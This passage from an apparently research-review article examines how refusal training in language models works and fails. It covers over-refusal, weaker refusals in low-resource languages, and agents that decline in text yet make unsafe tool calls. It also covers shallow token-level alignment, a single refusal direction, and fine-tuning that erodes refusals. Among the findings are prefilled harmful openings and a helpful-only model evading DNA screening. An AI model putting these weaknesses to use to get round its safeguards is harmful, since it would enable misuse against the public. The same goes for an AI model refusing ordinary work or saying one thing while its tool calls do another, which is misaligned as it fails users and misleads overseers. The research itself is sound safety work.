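But LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, so transcripts cannot be the whole explanation. A commenter on the post reported that Pythia 12B, another model with older and well-documented training data, refused 13%. Some refusals from both models were claims not to understand the request or not to be able to do it. Commenters also suggested that Gemma 2 may have seen fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests, because Google filtered "unsafe utterances" out of its pretraining data. Another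 suggestion was that the prompts cast the model as an "assistant", and human assistants sometimes refuse requests in ordinary writing. Transcripts probably explain the style of the newer models' refusals better than they explain why base models refuse at all.

Both this study and the one by Bianchi and colleagues used LLaMA 7B. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone it gave unsafe answers to 44 out of 50. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, it looks as though training a model to be helpful weakens its existing tendency to refuse, and a few hundred safety examples then restore and strengthen it.

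### Stock sentences and reasons

Refusals are also easy to learn because they are alike. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word refusals, found that 72% of the 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that stock refusal sentences, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", cause much of the over-refusal. They split each refusal in the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues into the stock sentence and the reason that followed it. They then fine-tuned base models on the sentence alone, the reason alone, or both, together with 1,024 ordinary examples. A model trained on reasons alone still declines to help. When asked how to blow up a house, it replies that doing so is illegal and dangerous, without first saying that it can't help.

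The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, and the harmful ones from two public collections, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Trained to write | Harmless prompts answered, 256 safety examples | Harmless prompts answered, 2,048 safety examples | Harmful prompts answered, 2,048 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence alone | 48% | 16% | 0–1% |
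| Reason alone | 71% | 70% | 0–2% |
| Sentence, then reason | 39% | 35% | 0–1% |

After training on 256 stock sentences, the model answered only 2–3% of the harmful prompts. Training on eight times as many could lower that figure by at most three percentage points, but it cut the share of harmless prompts answered by 32 points. Training on reasons avoided this loss. Llama-3.1-70B also answered more harmless prompts when trained on reasons, with 75% answered after training on 256 reasons and 38% after training on 256 stock sentences.

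Training on reasons alone was not always as safe. With 512 examples, Mistral-7B answered 12% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts after training on reasons and 2% after training on stock sentences. The measure of over-refusal was strict, because it counted an answer to a harmless prompt as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical warning. Users would have found some of those answers useful, so the 16% figure probably overstates over-refusal.

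Further experiments suggest that the model learns to connect alarming words with a fixed opening. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, compliance with the harmless prompts fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase is not a refusal. Replacing the single stock sentence with 15 different ones raised compliance from 39% to 55%, still well below the result for reasons alone.

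In another test, every version of the model trained on the same 256 harmful requests, but the stock sentence appeared only with requests containing a particular word, which differed between versions. The version whose word was "shoot" answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, while the other versions answered 88–90%. The version whose word was "steal" answered 52% of harmless "steal" prompts, while the others answered 64–70%.

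The first token can account for most of the supervised loss on a refusal, so a model can easily lower that loss by learning a fixed opening. Kim and Kim measured the model's uncertainty about its first token using entropy, which is zero when the model is certain. On harmful prompts, average entropy was 0.04 after training on refusal sentences with reasons and 1.11 after training on reasons alone. They also identified the words in 79 harmless prompts that most affected the first token. These were mainly risky-sounding words in 48 prompts for the model trained on refusal sentences with reasons, and in none for the model trained on reasons alone.

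Reasons that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, led to 80% compliance on the harmless prompts, compared with 66% for reasons that referred vaguely to "this kind of behaviour". Compliance with harmful requests was also slightly higher with the specific reasons, at 4–5% compared with 2–3%.

### Harmless look-alikes and reflection

Over-refusal can easily produce more mistakes than correct refusals, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful and 20,000 are harmless but sound harmful. A model that refuses 98% of the harmful ones and half of the look-alikes makes 980 correct refusals and 10,000 mistaken ones. (These figures are invented.)

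The most direct way to reduce over-refusal is to train the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. A model trained on "kill" in both a murder request and a question about closing a computer program can no longer rely on the word alone to decide whether to refuse. *FalseReject* (2025) provides training data of this kind, with written reasoning about whether each request is safe. It also argues that older tests such as XSTest had become too easy for the best models, so a high score on them does not mean that over-refusal is solved.

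Look-alikes work best when they match the harmful examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the harmless parts of each harmful training request, which it calls refusal triggers, and uses them to generate harmless requests. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous in a request about hacking but are everyday terms in database programming. In one experiment on Llama 2, the model refused many harmless requests when the harmful data was paired with ordinary Alpaca examples. With the matched examples, it refused far fewer, and the training still made it safer.

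Another remedy is to have the model think about the request before it refuses. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 base models, with 2 to 70 billion weights, on 1,800 ordinary examples and 200 harmful requests. In one version of the data, each harmful request came with a plain refusal. In the others, the refusal came after a short reflection that either the base model or GPT-4 had written about the request.

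Trained with plain refusals, Llama-2-70B answered 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Trained with GPT-4's reflections, it answered 96%, and its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0–1%. Reflections that the models wrote themselves helped less and sometimes made them slightly less safe. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, went from answering 7% of MaliciousInstruct prompts to 10%.

These results fit those of Kim and Kim, who found that compliance with harmless prompts rose from 39% to 60% when they moved the stock sentence from the beginning of the reply to the end, without adding a reflection. A reflection also moves the sentence to the end, after the model has described the request. OpenAI's deliberative alignment likewise puts the reasoning first.

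Commercial training already handles ordinary harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fairly well. Kim and Kim found that Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the harmless XSTest prompts and only 4–7% of the harmful ones. It did better on harmless prompts than any of Kim and Kim's own versions of the model, but was slightly less safe than most of them.

### Harms that were not in the training data

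The low compliance rates above are evidence that refusals extend to new requests, because the test prompts came from different collections than the training examples. However, direct requests about familiar crimes are the easy case.

Kim and Kim also tried four harder benchmarks, which include disguised requests and a wider range of harms. After training on 256 sentences with reasons, Llama-3.1-8B answered 2% of the AdvBench prompts, but 25% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, 27% in SORRY-Bench, 19% in WildJailbreak and 11% in JailbreakBench. The other three models of similar size answered somewhat fewer, averaging 14–16% across the four benchmarks. The benchmarks mix unfamiliar topics with unfamiliar phrasing, so we can't tell from these figures which causes more failures. The figures also average over many kinds of harm, so a model could score well while still answering technical questions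 about weapons.

### Other languages

Models refuse harmful requests less often in languages that are rare online. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) translated harmful and harmless requests into 23 languages and gave them to three small chat models. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Japanese, 78.9% in medium-resource languages such as Arabic and Hindi, and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Burmese.

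Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6% in high-resource languages to 28.8% in low-resource ones, while Gemma-2-9B's fell only from 94.5% to 70.3%. In most languages, including some where the models usually complied, a simple classifier could still detect harmfulness in their internal states, so the low refusal rates were not simply due to a failure to detect harm.

Refusal training in English alone closes only part of the gap. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built a dataset of refusals in 12 European languages. They started from public versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost their refusals and retrained them with DPO. The table shows how often the 70B model gave harmful answers to harmful requests. (Krasnodębska and colleagues counted Polish as low-resource, whereas Aziz and colleagues counted it as high-resource.)

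| Refusal training | Six high-resource languages | Six low-resource languages | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 68.7% | 73.3% |
| English only | 1.2% | 9.1% | 19.8% |
| All 12 languages | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Refusal training in English carried over well to German, Spanish and other high-resource languages but poorly to Slovenian and Slovak. Training in all 12 languages nearly eliminated the failures, but it also used 12 times as many examples, so part of the gain may come from the amount of data.

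For the 8B model, however, English-only training led to fewer harmful answers in the low-resource languages (3.3%) than training in all 12 languages did (6.0%). But the English-trained model often stopped replying in the user's language, so some of its apparent safety probably came from defaulting to English refusals.

Refusals transferred better between related languages. An 8B model trained only on Czech refusals gave harmful answers to 3.9% of Polish requests but 18.8% of Latvian ones. When trained only on Latvian refusals, the model answered 35% of harmful English requests.

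A model's answers to harmful requests in a low-resource language may also be less useful to an attacker. Before it lost its refusals, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66% on a general knowledge test in English but only 42% on the Lithuanian version.

### Agent tasks

An agent is a model that can act through software tools, for example by sending a payment or changing a record. Most refusal training and testing has used chat, where the model only has to decline in writing. An agent also has to avoid making the harmful tool call.

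In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Software checked the tool calls against 20 rules, which flagged actions such as retrieving protected patient data or skipping a required approval. The researchers then counted how many of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools but no added pressure.

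| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls among those refused in chat | Same, with a neutral system prompt | Same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The third column averages over all the system prompts in the experiment, including one that encouraged tool use. Qwen refused about as often as Llama in chat but was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe call. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders helped all five models, though Mistral barely improved.

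The chat and tool versions had the same purpose, but the tool versions named specific tools, so the difference in wording might explain part of the gap. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which one model received the same requests in both formats. It refused 58% of harmful requests in chat format and 3% in agent format.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) documents cases in which a model declined a request in its text but carried it out through a tool call. A grader that read only the text would have counted these as successful refusals.

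Models that handle images as well as text have a similar weakness. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that, on three safety benchmarks, models more often failed to refuse when they had tools than when they did not. The researchers attributed this partly to the original request getting lost among the tool results and partly to the model focusing on reporting what the tools had found. Showing the model the original request and image again just before its final answer restored some of the lost refusals.

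## What refusal training changes inside the model

Most of the evidence suggests that refusal training makes a small adjustment to a model rather than rewriting much of what it learned in pretraining. Researchers have looked for the change in the probabilities of the words the model writes, in its weights, and in the numbers it computes while it reads a request. A small adjustment would help explain why a model can lose its refusals even when someone fine-tunes it on harmless data.

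### The first few words

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a request x and a harmful answer with tokens h₁ to hₙ,

p(answer | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ | x, h₁) × … × p(hₙ | x, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁)

Training can make the answer unlikely by lowering the probability of a single token. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the probabilities of the remaining tokens, each given the tokens before it, multiply to 0.2, so the answer has a probability of 0.1. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged, the answer's probability falls to 0.0002. But if the model does write the first token, it will still finish the answer with a probability of 0.2.

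Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training works largely in this way. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers to 330 requests. At each position in an answer, they measured how far apart the two versions' predictions were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_chat(v) log(p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

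The sum runs over every possible next token v, and D is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

Base models usually refuse harmful requests when given the first few words of a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so refusal training could achieve most of its effect by teaching them to start one.

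The chat version of Llama-2-7B almost never gave a harmful answer when it generated the whole answer itself. When it continued from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and this rose to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens.

Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, because people who write example refusals naturally refuse from the first word. Reinforcement learning leaves the same gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening for the grader to score.

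Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on answers that begin badly and then recover. Each of their 256 "safety recovery examples" combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training makes the refusal the likelier continuation. The text switches abruptly, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, from instructions to "I cannot fulfill your request". The loss is

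L = 0.2 × [−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−log p(y′ | x′)]

averaged over the examples. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ paired with the chat model's own earlier answers y′, so that the model keeps answering them as it did before.

The researchers applied this training to the finished chat version of Llama-2-7B. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers before and after.

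| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Continuing from 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-generated jailbreaks, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-generated jailbreaks, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general helpfulness fell only slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model going from 51.8% to 49.5%. Recovery training helped most in the situation it imitated and less against jailbreaks. The model still lost its refusals when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful data.

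In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied which words matter rather than which positions. They identified the 50 tokens that the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B favoured most, relative to the base version, when responding to harmful requests. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising the scores of all 50 at every step cut unsafe answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. A model pushed towards "I" and "cannot" at every step might well refuse harmless requests too, so this experiment is better evidence of how refusals are worded than of how the model decides to refuse.

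A model can also begin to refuse and then produce harmful content. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, after fine-tuning on harmful examples had weakened its refusals. For 32 requests, the probability of a refusal at the start of the answer was still at least 90%. In 22 of those cases, the model began to refuse and then wrote harmful content, so protecting only the first few words of its answers would not have been enough.

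### Small changes to the weights

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's internal state, which is a list of numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's state separately, using thousands of small units called neurons.

The description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used models small enough to examine in detail. One learned during pretraining to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and the researchers then fine-tuned it to count b. The fine-tuning strings always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by making a small change to its old ability:

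number of b = g(number of a), where g(n) = n + 1

The function g is the wrapper. A model that had rarely counted b in pretraining learned this shortcut, and it failed on new strings that did not follow the pattern. It also stopped counting a correctly, but the ability came back when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons. They could also still read the number of a's from the model's internal states with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property.

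These results depended on fine-tuning the weights in small steps. When the steps were larger and the old ability was poorly suited to the new task, the probe became less accurate. Developers usually fine-tune in small steps, so the small-step results are probably more relevant to practice.

Jain and colleagues also tried to delete an ability from small models that write simple stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. To check whether fast relearning could just mean that twists are easy to learn, they also taught twists to a model whose pretraining data had contained none. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for this comparison model and for two fine-tuned models that started from the same level.

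| Training steps | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | Never pretrained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned twists much faster, which suggests that they had kept most of the ability.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied refusal training, mostly in small models trained on an artificial language. In this language, as in English, an instruction can be unsafe purely because of how its parts combine. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. The models learned to carry out safe instructions and to give a fixed refusal to unsafe ones.

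The researchers calculated ΔW, the change in the model's weights from before safety training to after it. Because an MLP multiplies the incoming state a by its weights, the training changes the result by ΔW × a. In the late layers they examined, ΔW × a was close to zero for safe instructions and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pushed the states in directions that the old weights hardly used, so safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters. The chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B had similar clusters.

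To test whether ΔW causes the refusals, the researchers added different multiples of it to the weights from before training. Multiples above 1 made a model trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe instructions. Successful jailbreaks produced internal states similar to those produced by safe instructions, so ΔW had little effect on them and the models complied. The models could still carry out the unsafe instructions after training, at least in this artificial language.

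### What preference optimisation leaves in place

DPO also seems to leave old abilities in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used it to make GPT-2 medium, a small early model, write fewer insults and obscenities. They wrote the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Each neuron compares the internal state x with a fixed pattern kᵢ. The closer the match, the more of its own vector vᵢ the neuron adds. Adding vᵢ makes some words more likely and others less likely. The researchers found neurons whose vectors made toxic words more likely.

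Lee and colleagues used DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text to cut a model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights, including the toxic vectors, hardly changed, and their cosine similarity to the old weights was above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. Many tiny changes in other weights had shifted the model's internal states so that they matched the toxic neurons' patterns less well. The researchers concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic components without removing them, and they were able to restore the toxic behaviour.

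*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) showed that this account was incomplete. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. When the researchers gave the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model the activity levels they had after DPO, the score fell only to 0.488, a drop about 3% as large as DPO's. Across four models, toxic neurons explained between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, with the highest share in GPT-2.

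The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from small shifts in activity across nearly all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the others increased it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity had been positive or negative before DPO. Reproducing the shifts in all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma.

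The toxic vectors still barely changed, which supports the conclusion that DPO leaves them in place. But DPO works around them through many small shifts, rather than mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons, as previously thought. Both studies measured offensive language, which is very different from technical knowledge about weapons.

### No separate place for safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked in five Llama and Qwen models for a part of the weights that holds the change made by refusal training, and did not find one (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*). If that change is small, developers might hope to find such a part so that they can protect it during later training.

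Researchers took the difference between each model's weights before and after safety training and extracted its strongest directions. They then fine-tuned each safety-trained model separately on maths problems and on harmful answers, keeping only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The directions made both kinds of training more effective than random directions did, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. When they trained on a mixture of maths and harmful examples and removed the same directions from the update, harmfulness and maths ability fell together.

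Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates, using a measure that is 0 for unrelated sets of directions and 1 for identical ones. The harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with the original safety training, even though it removed safety that this training had added. The main directions seem to be ones along which any training has a large effect.

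This is compatible with the 2024 results of Jain and colleagues, because a change to the weights can act mainly on unsafe inputs and still use directions that training on maths would also use. The overlap means that developers probably can't protect refusals by blocking changes along a few directions in the weights without also limiting what the model can learn.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each model, they found that refusal depended largely on one direction, a pattern of numbers that can be more or less strongly present in the model's internal state. Removing this direction made the models comply with many harmful requests they would normally have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined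 to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Refusal seems to use only a small part of a model's representations of right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested this in OLMo, an open model, by intervening on progressively larger parts of its moral representations. Intervening on larger parts had a greater effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusals levelled off at what intervening on a single harm direction could produce.

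Refusal training probably connects a model's existing ability to recognise harm with a new response. In 18 pairs of base and chat models, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that probes could already separate harmful from harmless requests in the base models. The chat models' MLPs pushed more strongly towards refusal, and this push was more concentrated in the late layers. This fits An, Kim and Kim's finding that models can learn to refuse harmful requests from training on refusals alone, without the requests.

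### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Businesses often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on maths problems only to 3.3%. For the chat version of Gemma-7B, the rate barely changed after training on any of the three tasks.

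A model might refuse less because it can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still can but no longer acts on the difference. The refusal rate would be the same in either case. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (November 2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, a study of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights.

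The researchers trained models on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions with answers, GSM8K contains maths word problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. They counted refusals as weakened if the compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. In the main set of seven models, each trained three times on every dataset, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The maths and medical data mostly had little effect, though GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B.

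For each original chat model, the researchers trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. A frozen probe works only if the fine-tuned model still represents harmfulness in the same way, whereas a newly trained probe could detect it even if fine-tuning had changed the representation. The researchers tested the probes on 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests not used in the probes' training.

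They applied the probes at the last token of the request, when the model has read all of it, and at the last token before the answer. The two positions differ because chat software inserts a few marker tokens after a request to show that it is the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its reply at the last of these markers.

At the end of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had before fine-tuning. Their AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, even a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

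Because AUROC was close to 1 almost everywhere, Cao and colleagues also measured how far apart the two kinds of request were:

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation

They divided d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the original, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Just before the answer, the median ratio was 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the others. The table also includes several checks on these figures.

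| Share of the original separation that remained (median) | End of request, refusals weakened | End of request, refusals held | Just before answer, refusals weakened | Just before answer, refusals held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe retrained on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other collections | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
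| Frozen probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Where refusals had weakened, the gap between the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests just before the answer fell to about 0.53 of its original size, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the median of 0.38. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had not moved. Harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones in nearly all comparisons (AUROC of at least 0.981), but at the original cut-off the probe now missed a median of 39% of them.

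Retraining the harmfulness probe recovered part of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, so fine-tuning had rearranged some of the information and weakened the rest. The probe for length, which is unrelated to harm, also got worse just before the answer, so some change at this point is a normal result of fine-tuning, which trains the model on how to begin its answers. But the harmfulness probe's results matched the changes in refusals much more closely than the length probe's did. In each of the eight original models, every version with weakened refusals kept less of the separation than every version whose refusals had held.

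The same pattern appeared in individual requests, scored on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the score just before the answer fell from 0.65 to 0.01 for a request for tools to scrape email addresses, and the model complied. The score at the end of that request rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90. For another request, about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, the score just before the answer fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined to help and gave a warning. The score reflects a tendency to refuse but does not by itself determine whether the model refuses.

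Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change just before the answer causes the loss of refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for causes more directly in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Training on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Examples chosen at random did about as much damage as those that conflicted most or least with the safety training, so the effect did not depend on a few unusual examples.

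Guo and colleagues decoded the internal state after each layer to see which words it favoured. After harmless fine-tuning, refusal words still grew stronger through the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer grew stronger earlier and ended up stronger than the refusal words. They then swapped internal states between the original and fine-tuned models. Swapping the late states switched the model between refusing and complying, with the strongest effect at the final layer. Some of this effect is unavoidable because the state after the final layer directly determines the next token. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the decision to refuse or comply is present in the late layers than that it originates there.

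In one study, harmless fine-tuning made a model's refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in part of the final layer's MLP, but made its answers to science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive. This may help explain why refusals break before general knowledge does. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each answer with a refusal-like phrase halved the rate of harmful answers.

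### Protecting the first few words

Since harmless fine-tuning mainly disturbs how answers begin, developers can try to hold the beginning in place. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss so that each token's influence on the weights is multiplied by

w = 2σ(β[log p_original − log p_new])

where p_original and p_new are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to the token. At the start of training the two are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the new model makes a token likelier than the original did, w falls, and the token has less and less influence. The constant β sets how quickly this happens. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become 2.7 times as likely as before, w is about 0.24 with β = 2 but still 0.95 with β = 0.1. The model is therefore free to learn the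 later parts of an answer but can't easily change how it begins.

With this limit, training Llama-2-7B's chat version on conversation summaries raised its rate of harmful answers only to 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without the limit. The quality score for its summaries was 50.1 instead of 51.7. The drop was larger for maths, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The method helps a company that wants to keep refusals intact while training the model, but it doesn't stop someone with a copy of an open-weight model from using the ordinary loss instead.

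### Recognising harm and knowing how to cause it

A model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, even after fine-tuning on harmful examples. After such training, the three code-writing models that Tian and colleagues studied complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests, but probes on their late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97. The researchers trained new probes for each model, so the result shows that the information was still there, though its form may have changed.

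The probes test only whether the model's internal states distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so they can't show that a model that has lost its refusals has kept its dangerous knowledge. A model could tell from its topic and wording that a question about nerve agents is harmful without knowing any of the chemistry needed to answer it.

Much of the distinction can be detected without a language model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier based only on which words a request contained had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. Probes on three base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, almost as high as the 0.946 to 0.976 for their chat versions. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence of what refusal training added.

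Another reason for Cao and colleagues' near-perfect scores is that their harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from collections that the probes had not been trained on, AUROC at the end of the request fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 in the original chat models. When the harmless requests were written to look harmful, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.93. At the original cut-off, probes at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests. Probes just before the answer flagged 97% to 99% of them, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless look-alikes. Probes at that later point seem to detect the model's tendency to refuse, including its tendency to refuse harmless requests.

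Even when a probe can read a property, the model may not use it. The OLMo experiment found that much of what the model represented about morality had no additional effect on its refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful prompts produced internal states that varied mostly along the same directions. A probe can still separate the two groups because it needs only one direction in which they differ, even if that direction plays only a small part in the model's other computations.

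The experiments on wrappers come closer to testing whether abilities survive, but the abilities they tested were counting letters and writing plot twists. Guo and colleagues tested general science. None of these studies measured knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

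## Dangerous capability measured behind the refusals

Refusal training appears to leave most of a model's weapons-related knowledge in place. Several groups have tested models with and without their refusals on knowledge questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and the scores were almost the same. Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so it is less clear how much practical help a model could give once it stops refusing.

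### One model tested in three ways

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a launch candidate with the usual refusal training and a helpful-only (or "railfree") version with no learned refusals. OpenAI switched off the separate filters that block risky biology requests, so the tests measured the models themselves.

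In one task, the model had to get genetic sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The launch candidate refused outright. The helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on this task, by reliably finding a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

SecureBio also gave the launch candidate four sets of difficult questions about biology research and laboratory work. The model answered them and outscored every human specialist who had taken the same tests. On World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5.

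Testing the released model shows what an ordinary user would get, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Exam-style questions avoid this problem only if the model answers them, and they are only a proxy for the dangerous material. A helpful-only version can be tested directly, but outsiders rarely get access to one, and it may differ from the released model in more than its refusals.

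### Chemistry scores with and without refusals

In the chemistry comparison described in the first section, Bowen and colleagues measured both knowledge and compliance in released models. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests far more often. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

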